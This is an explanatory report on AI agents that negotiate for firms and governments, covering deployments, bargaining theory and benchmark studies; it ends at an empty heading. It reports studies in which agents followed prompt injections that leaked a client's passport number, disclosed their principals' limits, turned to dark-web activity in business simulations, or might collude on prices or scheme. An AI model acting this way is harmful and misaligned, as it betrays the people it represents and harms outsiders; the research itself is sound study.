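# AI agents that negotiate and act for companies and governments

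## AI agents that bargain for companies and governments

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Some large companies have used such agents to negotiate with their suppliers since the early 2020s, and some suppliers have responded by using their own agents since late 2025. Governments have so far used AI mostly for advice when dealing with one another.

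For example, a retailer that needs warehouse shelving might tell its agent to pay at most $100,000, while a shelving maker tells its own agent to accept no less than $80,000. The two agents might then trade offers and settle at $88,000. The retailer and the maker are the principals, the parties for which the agents act. In diplomacy, the principal is a government. Each side's counterpart is the other side's agent or the firm behind it. A principal gives its agent a mandate, which consists of a goal, limits and the authority to agree to something.

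The retailer's 100 and the maker's 80 are their reservation values, the worst prices each would accept. Any price in the bargaining range between 80 and 100 leaves both firms better off than no deal. The surplus is their total gain from a deal, here 100 − 80 = 20, and the price determines only how they split it. At 88, the retailer gains 12 and the maker 8; at 97, the retailer gains 3 and the maker 17.

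If the retailer's limit were 75, there would be no bargaining range, and the two agents would do best to end the talks quickly. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a marketplace that students built around this idea. An algorithm first compares what buyers and sellers have posted on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and it opens a negotiation between their agents only where the two overlap. Most negotiators get no such help, because neither side wants to reveal its limit. A retailer that learned the maker's limit was 80 would offer 81. Facts that affect the deal but are known to only one side are called private information, and they can prevent a deal that both sides would have liked.

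Price is rarely the only term. Suppose the maker is short of cash, so payment on delivery is worth 5 to it and costs the retailer only 2. Adding this term to the contract raises the surplus from 20 to 23. Much of what companies now hand to agents is trades like this.

### What companies have deployed

The best-documented case is Walmart, which negotiates with suppliers using a chatbot from a company called Pactum. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt (a Walmart vice president) and colleagues, reports that about a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated. Paying more human buyers to negotiate with these "tail-end" suppliers would have cost more than the better terms were worth, but negotiating by chatbot was cheap.

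Walmart's pilot covered goods and services that it uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to the conference organizer ProcureCon Supply Chain, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 or so suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and won an average of 35 more days to pay. It later extended the tool to transport rates and some goods for resale. By July 2026, Walmart was using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026).

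Pactum claimed that Walmart saved an average of 3% in simultaneous talks with 2,000 suppliers, in a statement quoted by FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which followed dozens of organizations up to 2023, reports savings of 7% to 10%. These numbers probably cover different contracts and periods, and they all measure the buyer's gain, not how buyer and supplier split the surplus. Suppliers did get some concessions, such as earlier payment or better notice before termination, and 83% of those surveyed liked being able to make a counteroffer. But many of them had never been able to negotiate with Walmart before, so they were comparing the chatbot with a take-it-or-leave-it form.

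In these systems, the buyer's staff decide most of what matters before talks begin. They choose which suppliers to approach and which trade-offs are acceptable, such as a discount in exchange for faster payment, or 60 days' written notice in place of a right to cancel at will. The buyer then steps out, and the chatbot presents alternatives to a human representing the supplier, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The tools of that period were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always led to the same outcome, so a surprising deal was nearly impossible. Newer agents built on language models can bargain in free text. Liang and Xu (2026) point out in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that the written instructions given to these agents largely serve as a mandate.

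Pactum still sells roughly this arrangement. The customer sets "the ask and the limits once", according to Pactum's *Capture savings*, and agents then pursue the same goal with every supplier in scope. The company says that more than 50 large enterprises run $55 billion of spending through Pactum, though its agents may not have negotiated all of it. The logistics company project44 offers a similar product for freight. Customers set rate thresholds, eligible carriers and contract parameters, and the agent can negotiate renewals on its own within those limits, Air Freight News reports.

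An agent's authority varies between firms, and even between tasks in one firm. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a range of arrangements. In the most cautious, software drafts a contract renewal and a person decides whether to send it. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, the system bargains over price and improves with repeated rounds against the same supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart's system has the most authority, settling replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. People still handle large contracts and important suppliers. Even an interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) that promotes Pactum includes the caveat that strategic suppliers need human judgment.

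In most of these deployments, agents have bargained with people. The clearest numbers on agents facing other agents come from Keelvar, which sells sourcing software. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, by its chief executive (Holland, 2026), counts the "sourcing events" on Keelvar's platform, each of which is one competition for a purchase. By July 2026, agents ran the buyer's side in about 90% of them. Supplier agents first appeared in December 2025, in 74 events. In July 2026 they took part in 1,420, or roughly 8% of that month's total. That count was unusually high, nearly triple June's, and the three-month average was 668.

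That growth is fast, but it is on one platform whose vendor has a product to sell, and the bargaining is narrow. A supplier encodes its pricing logic once, and its agent then uses that logic to submit bids and revises those bids when the buyer's system returns automatic feedback. This works where a formula can produce the price and requests come in constantly, as in spot freight, parcels and packaging reorders. The automated steps that Holland lists end with a recommended winner, so software does not necessarily sign the contract in an "agent-operated" event. People still run about 1,700 events a month on the platform, mostly the largest and most strategic ones. Holland predicts that agents will face each other in more than half of all events by the end of 2027, but has an interest in that outcome. Open-ended bargaining between two language-model agents still happens mostly in research simulations,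 which cover thousands of negotiations.

### What governments have deployed

For governments, the important distinction is between AI that advises officials and AI that is authorized to make agreements on the state's behalf. Public examples of advice are easy to find. In late November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, explained how AI helps prepare for international talks. He said one can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make the text reflect Russia's position and concerns more fully. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes the remarks. 24 Kanal's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), a Ukrainian report, links them to the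 talks on a peace deal with Ukraine, but the passage APN quotes is general and names no negotiation.

In Dmitriev's account, a person asks the AI questions and takes the answers into the negotiation. Even using AI only for advice can be awkward for a government if the provider, the company whose model the AI runs on, is from the other side's country. APN noted that it was unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, since the envoy had recently described discussing Russia with the American model Grok.

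As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have let an AI agent conduct or conclude a negotiation with another government. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for companies, because vendors advertise their procurement customers, whereas states have reasons to hide how they use AI in diplomacy and intelligence, and their suppliers have contractual reasons to keep quiet. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) conclude that the most consequential deployments are the least visible. They were able to document growing interest in AI for analysis, planning and decision support. There is also little outside testing. Their search of nearly 80,000 research records found 12 papers on evaluating AI for this kind of work.

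Governments are giving AI agents more freedom to act within their own countries. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), by a group of officials from several countries, describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act, and warns that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. It covers public administration, including benefits, licences and emergency services. An agency that lets software process licence applications is not letting it bargain with a foreign ministry, but the agency may pick up habits and suppliers that make that step easier.

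### Firms have courts above them and states mostly do not

If the shelving maker takes the retailer's money and delivers nothing, the retailer can sue, and a court can order the maker to pay. This is a large part of why the retailer could rely on the maker's promise. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because whoever made it can't break it or would lose by doing so. Contract law makes it easy for firms to make such commitments, but the law also limits what they may agree to. For example, a competition authority can punish two shelving makers for fixing their prices, even if both want the agreement. Revilla and Saenz write that a company is responsible when its AI tool makes a mistake.

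States have treaties and some international courts, but those courts can usually hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted their authority, and no world police force carries out the judgments. Governments mostly enforce agreements themselves, by withdrawing their own concessions, imposing tariffs or sanctions, or taking the breach into account in later negotiations. Pozniak and Sania add that states can negotiate to dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules, which no supplier can do to a commercial court.

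In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). If either country broke this understanding, the other would have no court in which to sue, and could only object, retaliate or stop complying too.

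The difference between companies and governments is one of degree, since firms that trade for decades often protect the relationship and never go to court, and states do accept rulings from trade panels. But it affects how much harm an agent's mistake can do. A company's procurement agent that misreads its counterpart overpays for shelving or loses a supplier. A government can use export controls and armed force, and its errors may hurt citizens of another country, who have no vote and no legal claim. Pozniak and Sania also observe that states cannot stage a trial crisis to test the software.

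Governments' goals are also harder to write down than the retailer's limit of 100. A government may want security, economic advantage, legitimacy abroad and political survival at home, and a legislature may have to ratify whatever its negotiators agree to. The government may have no single number at which it would walk away, or its ministries may disagree about the number.

### Three ways agents fail together

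AI agents that work well alone can still do badly when they interact with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures into three kinds according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. It illustrates them with real events and experiments but does not estimate how often each kind occurs. When the report came out in February 2025, groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare.

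Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals fail to act in ways that fit together. Hammond and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the agents have the same goal. For example, both shelving agents might want delivery on 3 March, but one treats that as the day the truck leaves and the other as the day it arrives. The mistake is unintentional and benefits nobody.

Conflict arises when agents have different goals and fail to cooperate, even though cooperation would have benefited both. For example, the retailer's agent refuses to go above 85, the maker's agent refuses to go below 95, and they end the negotiation. Each held out for a larger share of a surplus of 20, and they lost all of it. Between governments, conflict can take the form of escalation, in which each side answers the other with more force or pressure, as when a government responds to a tariff with a counter-tariff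 or mobilizes because another has.

Collusion is coordination between agents that benefits their principals at the expense of outsiders, in settings such as markets where the public wants rivals to compete. Suppose three shelving makers could each supply the retailer for 80. Competition would push the price down toward 80. If their bidding agents all hold at 99, the retailer still buys, since 99 is under its limit, and nearly all of the surplus goes to the makers. Because the deal goes through and no agent disobeys, the three firms may see this as good performance.

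AI safety researchers mostly study whether a system does what its principal wants. Hammond and colleagues argue that this is not enough to prevent conflict, because agents that faithfully serve rival principals will pursue competing goals. An obedient agent can also join a price-fixing scheme that its principal is happy to profit from. Yet they write that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, where these failures cannot appear.

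## Turning a principal's goal into an agent's instructions

An agent can be faithful only to the goal it receives. The retailer in the shelving example told its agent to pay at most $100,000, but it also wants shelves that hold the weight and arrive before the warehouse opens. Before those wishes become a contract, people in the company have to agree on what matters, someone has to write it down, a model has to interpret the text, and the agent has to keep to its mandate while the maker's side pushes back. The goal can change at each of these steps.

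### From wishes to a written mandate

Departments of one company want different things. Purchasing staff may earn bonuses for savings, while the finance department wants to pay late and the warehouse manager wants the shelves by 3 March. If purchasing writes the mandate, the agent may win a discount by accepting delivery two weeks after the opening, and purchasing will record a success. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that incentives at one level of an institution often distort values at the next. On a social media platform, for example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the company and then quarterly revenue for investors. The argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate how much a typical company loses this way.

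Dividing the work among several agents might recreate the problem in software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, simulated organizations of AI agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. Business scores rose while ethics lagged, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

Even one person with clear wishes has trouble passing them on. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and had a Claude agent trade for another book. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the market still fell short of what was possible, mostly because the agents knew too little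 about their people rather than because they traded badly. Although a company's mandate is usually longer than a five-minute chat, it still leaves out anything staff know but didn't think to write down.

A mandate with a goal and no limits is riskier still. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum et al., 2026) gave agents simulated businesses to run and told them to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt. Mounting losses changed which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the solutions they found were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. A real owner would presumably want profits within the law, but a one-line goal omits that limit.

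People also differ in how well they instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra treat delegation as a chain from a principal's instruction to an agent's action to an outcome. They found that principals' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the differences in outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from dealings between humans. The agents had no access to their principals' characteristics, so the obvious explanation is that these differences came through the instructions. The economists call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's objective "machine fluency", and found that it varies significantly between people and that their traits predict it. Two purchasing officers with the same limit and the same model might therefore still get different prices.

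The usual worry about a human agent is moral hazard, in which the agent serves their own interests because the principal can't observe what they do. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), Imas and colleagues add "specification hazard", meaning trouble that starts with the instructions. A company can reduce moral hazard by watching its agent more closely, but this helps less with a badly written mandate, because the agent may be following it exactly.

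### The model's own habits

How an agent negotiates depends on its model's training as well as its instructions. Anthropic re-ran each Project Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report (Colliander, 2026), gives the figures. Of the agents for 201 employees, half were told to be ruthless and half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved results about six times as much. Colleagues swapping books have little at stake, so this ratio may not carry over to supply contracts. But a company that plans to run its agent on the cheapest model may gain more from switching to a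 stronger one than from spending weeks on the wording of the mandate.

Some of an agent's habits could benefit its counterpart. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five leading models behave as though they care about the welfare of other models. Two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for other models. The tests used situations such as a model supervising a distressed subagent, so it is only a guess that an Opus agent would concede more to another Opus agent in a negotiation. A firm would have trouble noticing such concessions because it may not know which model its counterpart uses.

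Training can also produce goals that conflict with the principal's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes this argument, citing evidence of scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals their principals did not give them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that quirks harmless in one agent compound when many interact.

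### Keeping to the mandate under pressure

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test of whether agents represent their principals faithfully when a counterpart pushes back. The test has 252 everyday situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales. Each comes in seven versions with different counterpart tactics, for 1,764 scenarios in all. The counterpart makes concessions by a fixed formula, so every agent faces the same opponent.

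Liu took five duties from American agency law: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Each agent in the test has two limits. It may accept a deal up to the first limit on its own, must ask its principal about anything between the two, and must never cross the second. If the retailer's agent has limits of 90 and 100, it would breach loyalty by agreeing to 103 and obedience by agreeing to 95 without asking. It would breach confidentiality by telling the maker that the retailer can go up to 100. Candor includes reporting offers accurately to the principal, and diligence includes appealing when an institution stonewalls.

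An agent achieves "faithful success" if it gets the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the right outcome is to walk away. A simple, carefully written program achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios, so the task is feasible. The 17 language models that Liu tested had success rates of 6% to 75%.

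These models reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which breached at least one of the three duties. The share was 18% for the most faithful model and 96% for the worst. Many of the breaches would be hard for a principal to spot from the terms, since 29% of the agreements with a breach still beat the principal's limit. Ranking the 17 models by how often they reached deals gave nearly the same order as ranking them by faithful success (a rank correlation of 0.90), but a model's deal rate is a much weaker guide to whether any particular deal is sound.

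The models were much better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. They agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model, but told the counterpart the limit in 2% to 80%. In one case, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint without an agreement "at or above $145", and the deal closed at $145. Liu also added one sentence stating the limit to the careful program's messages, and the program's average share of the achievable surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. This is a worst case, because the scripted counterpart exploits every disclosed limit, whereas today's language models often fail to use a limit they have learned.

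Prompt injection, in which the counterpart's message contains text posing as an instruction to the agent, was the most effective pressure on average. For example, a fake compliance check got one agent to hand over its client's passport number and home address. Agents followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included them, and the overall breach rate rose by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterpart. Lowball offers cut faithful success by 7 points, and stonewalling cut it by 9. False deadlines and invented policy limits made almost no difference.

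Mandates also went out of date. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. This is a concern for any company that sets its limits once and then leaves the agent to negotiate with hundreds of suppliers.

Liu tried some remedies on one model. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt had no significant effect on faithful success. A software check on binding steps removed nearly all the unauthorized agreements but didn't reduce the disclosures, because it did not read the messages. The scenarios involve consumers, and the models were open-weight, with up to 120 billion parameters and mostly with extended reasoning switched off. The strongest commercial models would probably do better, but Liu's results can't show by how much.

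### Giving an agent a goal other than one's own

The distortions described so far are accidental, but a principal can also gain by distorting its instructions on purpose, which economists call strategic delegation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a government whose negotiators are bound by law to a fixed position. If the legislature won't meet in time to change the law, the other side knows that pressing for more is pointless, so the negotiators are in a stronger position than they would be with full discretion.

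John Vickers (1985), and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), applied the idea to competing firms whose owners hire managers. The same analysis works for AI agents. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 40 minus the two firms' total output. Each firm's agent decides how much to make. An agent that treats its unit cost as c, and expects the rival to make r units, does best by making (40 − c − r) / 2.

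If both agents seek profit, they use the true cost of 10. Each makes (40 − 10 − 10) / 2 = 10 units, the price is 20, and each owner earns 10 × 10 = 100.

Now A's owner tells its agent to treat the cost as 2.5, and B's agent knows it. A's agent will produce more for any given output from B, so B's agent does best to cut back. A produces 15 units and B produces 7.5, and the price falls to 17.5. The true margin is 7.5 per unit, so A's owner earns 112.5 and B's owner earns 56.25. A's owner has made more profit by telling its agent to pursue something other than profit. In Fershtman and Judd's terms, this is like rewarding a manager partly for sales, since an agent that ignores three-quarters of its costs acts as if its goal were three-quarters revenue and one-quarter profit.

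B's owner can do the same. Each owner's best choice is to set its agent's cost figure at (20 − the rival's figure) / 4, which is 2.5 if the rival uses 10. When both owners choose this way, both figures are 4. Each agent then makes 12 units, the price falls to 16, and each owner earns 6 × 12 = 72. Both would prefer the 100 they started with, but if one owner went back to profit-seeking and the other did not, the one that went back would earn less than 72.

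| Mandates | Output of A and B | Price | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the true cost, 10 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| A uses 2.5, and B's agent knows | 15 and 7.5 | 17.5 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| A uses 2.5, and B's agent does not know | 13.75 and 10 | 16.25 | 85.9 | 62.5 |
| Both use 4, and both agents know | 12 and 12 | 16 | 72 | 72 |

A's gain comes entirely from B's decision to cut back. If B's agent can't see or infer the new mandate, it assumes A's agent is an ordinary profit-seeker and keeps making 10 units. A's agent then makes 13.75, the price drops to 16.25, and A's owner earns about 86, less than the 100 from honest instructions. When mandates are hidden, each owner therefore does best by telling its agent the true cost, and both earn 100 again.

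Announcing the mandate may not be enough either. Once B has cut back to 7.5 units, A's owner would like to secretly restore the true cost, make 11.25 units and earn about 127. B's owner can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe an announcement about a prompt that A can rewrite in a minute. A rival might still infer a mandate from an agent's behavior over many rounds, such as its bids in hundreds of freight auctions.

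The same logic applies to bargaining. If the maker knows that the retailer's agent can't go above 85, it has to settle for at most 85 or lose the sale, even though the retailer would have paid 100. Disclosing a binding limit of 85 can therefore win the retailer most of the surplus, whereas disclosing the true limit of 100 gives the surplus to the maker. But if the maker has bound its own agent to accept no less than 95, the deal is lost. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021), which presents a model meant for diplomacy and for firms' division managers, finds that a principal can sometimes benefit from sending a biased agent with private information about the cost of agreement, but that the talks can also involve wasteful delay.

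Customers gain in the output example, because the price falls from 20 to 16. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices instead of quantities, owners prefer managers who pursue sales less aggressively, which keeps prices higher. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) extends the concern to AI by modeling the design of agents as a game between the parties who deploy them. It shows that the game's equilibria can harm everyone and proposes mediators that would change the designers' incentives.

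### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

After a bad result, a principal will want to know whether its own agent failed to serve it or whether two obedient agents failed to work together. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give a mathematical way to distinguish these two cases. A delegation game records what each combination of the agents' moves is worth to the agents and, separately, to their principals, who make no moves themselves. They call problems between an agent and its own principal failures of control and problems between agents failures of cooperation.

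Control problems and cooperation problems can each come from poor alignment or poor capability. A retailer's agent has a control problem of alignment if it tries to get a discount and ignores the delivery date, and one of capability if it wants the right date but misreads the calendar. Two firms' agents have a cooperation problem if their goals clash, or if they can't find a deal that would suit both. Sourbut and colleagues define measures from 0 to 1 for alignment and capability in each kind of problem, four in all, and prove that any one can vary while the others stay fixed.

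In one example, two driverless cars each choose between a highway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 if both take the highway and by 2 if both take the beach road. Suppose the passengers agree with these values. Each car does better on the highway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, they would have got 6 and 2, an average of 4. Each car served its passenger perfectly, so the average loss of 1 is entirely due to the cars' failure to cooperate.

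The loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are games with perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents in which the only equilibrium costs the principals almost everything they could have lost. They also prove an upper limit on how far the principals' average welfare falls short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w★ − w₀)] + remainder

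The misalignment term grows as the agents' goals diverge from their principals' goals. w★ is the best average welfare the agents could reach, w₀ is the welfare in the worst equilibrium between error-free agents, and wₑ is the welfare in the worst outcome with their actual error rates. CC is the agents' collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder is zero if the agents weigh the parties' interests in the same proportions as the principals do. For the two cars, the misalignment, error and remainder terms are all zero and r is 1, which leaves a loss of (1 − CC) × (4 − 3). This loss ranges from 1 if the cars can't coordinate to 0 if they coordinate perfectly.

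The error term can matter because small mistakes by several agents can compound into a large loss, even in a game where error-free agents would do perfectly. In experiments on small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed play. Estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved and seeing them act both alone and together.

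Sourbut and colleagues' distinction between cooperation and control helps explain the output example. Their focus is not on how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, which is the subject of strategic delegation. The two owners could jointly earn the most, 112.5 each, if their agents made 7.5 units apiece. Profit-seeking agents earn them 100 each, so each owner loses 12.5 to a failure of cooperation. The further fall from 100 to 72 comes from control that the owners deliberately gave up.

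The approach is limited because its measure counts only the principals' welfare, so a cartel would score very well. In the example, if the agents "cooperated" to reach 112.5, customers would pay 25 instead of 20.

### What an agent owes the other side

Most of the duties in Liu's test protect the principal. The duty of candor also forbids the agent from making false factual claims on the principal's behalf. But the published results count only misreports to the principal, so they do not show how often the agents lied to counterparts.

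Human negotiators have some legal duties to the other side. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the commentary, however, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material fact. The retailer's lawyer could probably say that the retailer won't pay more than 85, but could not invent a rival offer of 82. These duties vary by country. French law requires good faith in negotiations before a contract, while English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith. A mandate that says only "get the best price" leaves the agent to work out which bluffs are allowed in each country.

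In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers push for their clients while respecting a reasonable outcome. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's summary of the article, Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". It has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. A summary on the Chinese news site ifeng adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other on behalf of people with conflicting goals. The reported uses are personal, such as haggling over a purchase or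 negotiating a salary, but a firm's agent would raise the same questions.

The Project Swap researchers looked to regulated professions for a model. They noted that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggested that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

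An agent can be loyal to its principal without harming the counterpart. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a randomized study of negotiations between several parties, found that about half of the benefit from delegating to an AI agent went to people who had not used one, apparently because the agents improved the offers available to everyone. But fairness can sometimes leave the principal worse off. In Project Swap, some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that the employees they represented had ranked lower, so that every participant would get one. The employees lost little by this, but a company might not want its purchasing agent to be generous with suppliers unless the mandate allows it.

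## How two companies' agents settle price and terms

Once they have their mandates, the retailer's agent and the shelving maker's agent have to agree on a price between $80,000 and $100,000. Economists worked out how rational parties would do this long before language models could negotiate, and researchers now use their results as a benchmark for AI agents.

### Taking turns when delay is costly

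In alternating-offer bargaining, one side proposes a price, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the next round. The talks continue until someone accepts. Ariel Rubinstein (1982) added the assumption that delay makes a gain worth less to each party. A party with a patience of 0.9, for example, values a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain now. He also assumed that each side knows the other's limit and patience.

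Suppose the retailer proposes first and has patience d1, while the maker has patience d2. Let x be the share of the surplus that the retailer gets whenever it proposes, and y the share that the maker gets whenever the maker proposes. If the maker rejects an offer, it can get y in the next round, which is worth d2·y today. The maker will therefore accept d2·y and the retailer keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y. When the maker proposes, the same reasoning gives y = 1 − d1·x. Combining these equations gives the first proposer's share:

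x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%. The retailer offers about 89.5 and the maker accepts immediately. If the maker's patience drops to 0.8, perhaps because it needs cash, the retailer gets 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%, and the price falls to about 85.7. Rational parties in this model never haggle, because the opening offer reflects what each could gain by waiting.

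A known limit on the number of rounds changes the split, because whoever makes the last offer can demand everything. If both sides have a patience of 0.9, a ten-round limit reduces the first proposer's share from 53% to 34%, because the other side would make the tenth offer.

### What private information costs

Real agents rarely know each other's limits. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that if neither side can then be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, every voluntary, self-financing procedure will miss some worthwhile deals, however clever the agents are. A procedure is voluntary if nobody expects to lose by taking part, and self-financing if no outsider adds money.

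Firms tell the truth about their limits only if it is profitable. A platform could make honesty safe by asking both firms for their limits, then charging the retailer the maker's stated limit and paying the maker the retailer's stated limit. Neither firm could improve its own price by lying. But if the maker's limit is 80 and the retailer's is 100, the retailer pays 80 and the maker receives 100, so the platform has to add 20, which is the whole surplus. If nobody adds money, firms gain by misstating their limits, and some deals fail.

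To see the size of the loss, suppose the buyer's limit and the seller's limit are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the buyer's limit is higher, the gap g between them has density 1 − g. If every worthwhile trade went through, the average gain would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 instead gives an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the ideal. The parties miss the 44% of worthwhile trades with the least to gain.

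A simple sealed-bid procedure can reach this maximum. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) found an equilibrium in which a buyer with limit v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, with prices scaled from 0 to 1. If 1 represents $100,000, the retailer with its limit of $100,000 would bid only $75,000. The maker needs at least $80,000, so the firms would lose a deal worth $20,000.

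The loss disappears if the firms know enough about each other. If both know that the retailer would pay more than 90 and the maker would take less than 85, a fixed price of 87 lets every deal go through. Companies that have traded with each other for years may know nearly this much.

### How reliably AI agents reach sound deals

Liang and Xu measured how close language models come to the theoretical results. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. The agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds, and can add free-text messages to their offers. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The seller considers both equally likely.

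In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. This is consistent with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because a profitable deal always existed in this game and both sides knew it.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in a benchmark that adapts Rubinstein's model to a buyer with private information. In the benchmark, a buyer who makes the first offer reveals its demand through the quantity it requests, and the seller accepts. A seller who goes first makes an offer that suits a high-demand buyer, and a low-demand buyer counters in the second round. The AI sellers instead first offered about 60 units on average, halfway between the two demand levels, and the agents then reached a deal by trial and error. If each round reduces the deal's value as much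 as the prompts specified, the agents lost 34% of the surplus. But a round takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

In the weakest tier of models, at least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the prompts told both sides to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and 0.0% in the strongest. Two older models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, produced nearly all of these contracts, usually because the buyer overestimated its revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but can reason before it answers, had a rate of 2.9%.

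A model that avoids selling at a loss to a copy of itself may still do so when it faces a stronger counterpart. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models bought and sold goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings, playing against each other and against themselves. In a third of the negotiations, no price fell within both sides' limits. In those cases, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer. With any other model as the buyer, sellers did this at most 0.4% of the time on average.

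When a deal was possible, the agents closed it 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the buyer's model. The setup made this fairly easy, since sellers' limits were always below the low end of past market prices and both agents could look those prices up.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that a Yale news roundup of 5 December 2026 featured an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. It doesn't name the authors or the models, but the figures match this tournament, and four of the tournament's five authors work at Yale. All five models date from 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence of which current model bargains best.

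### Stronger models against weaker ones

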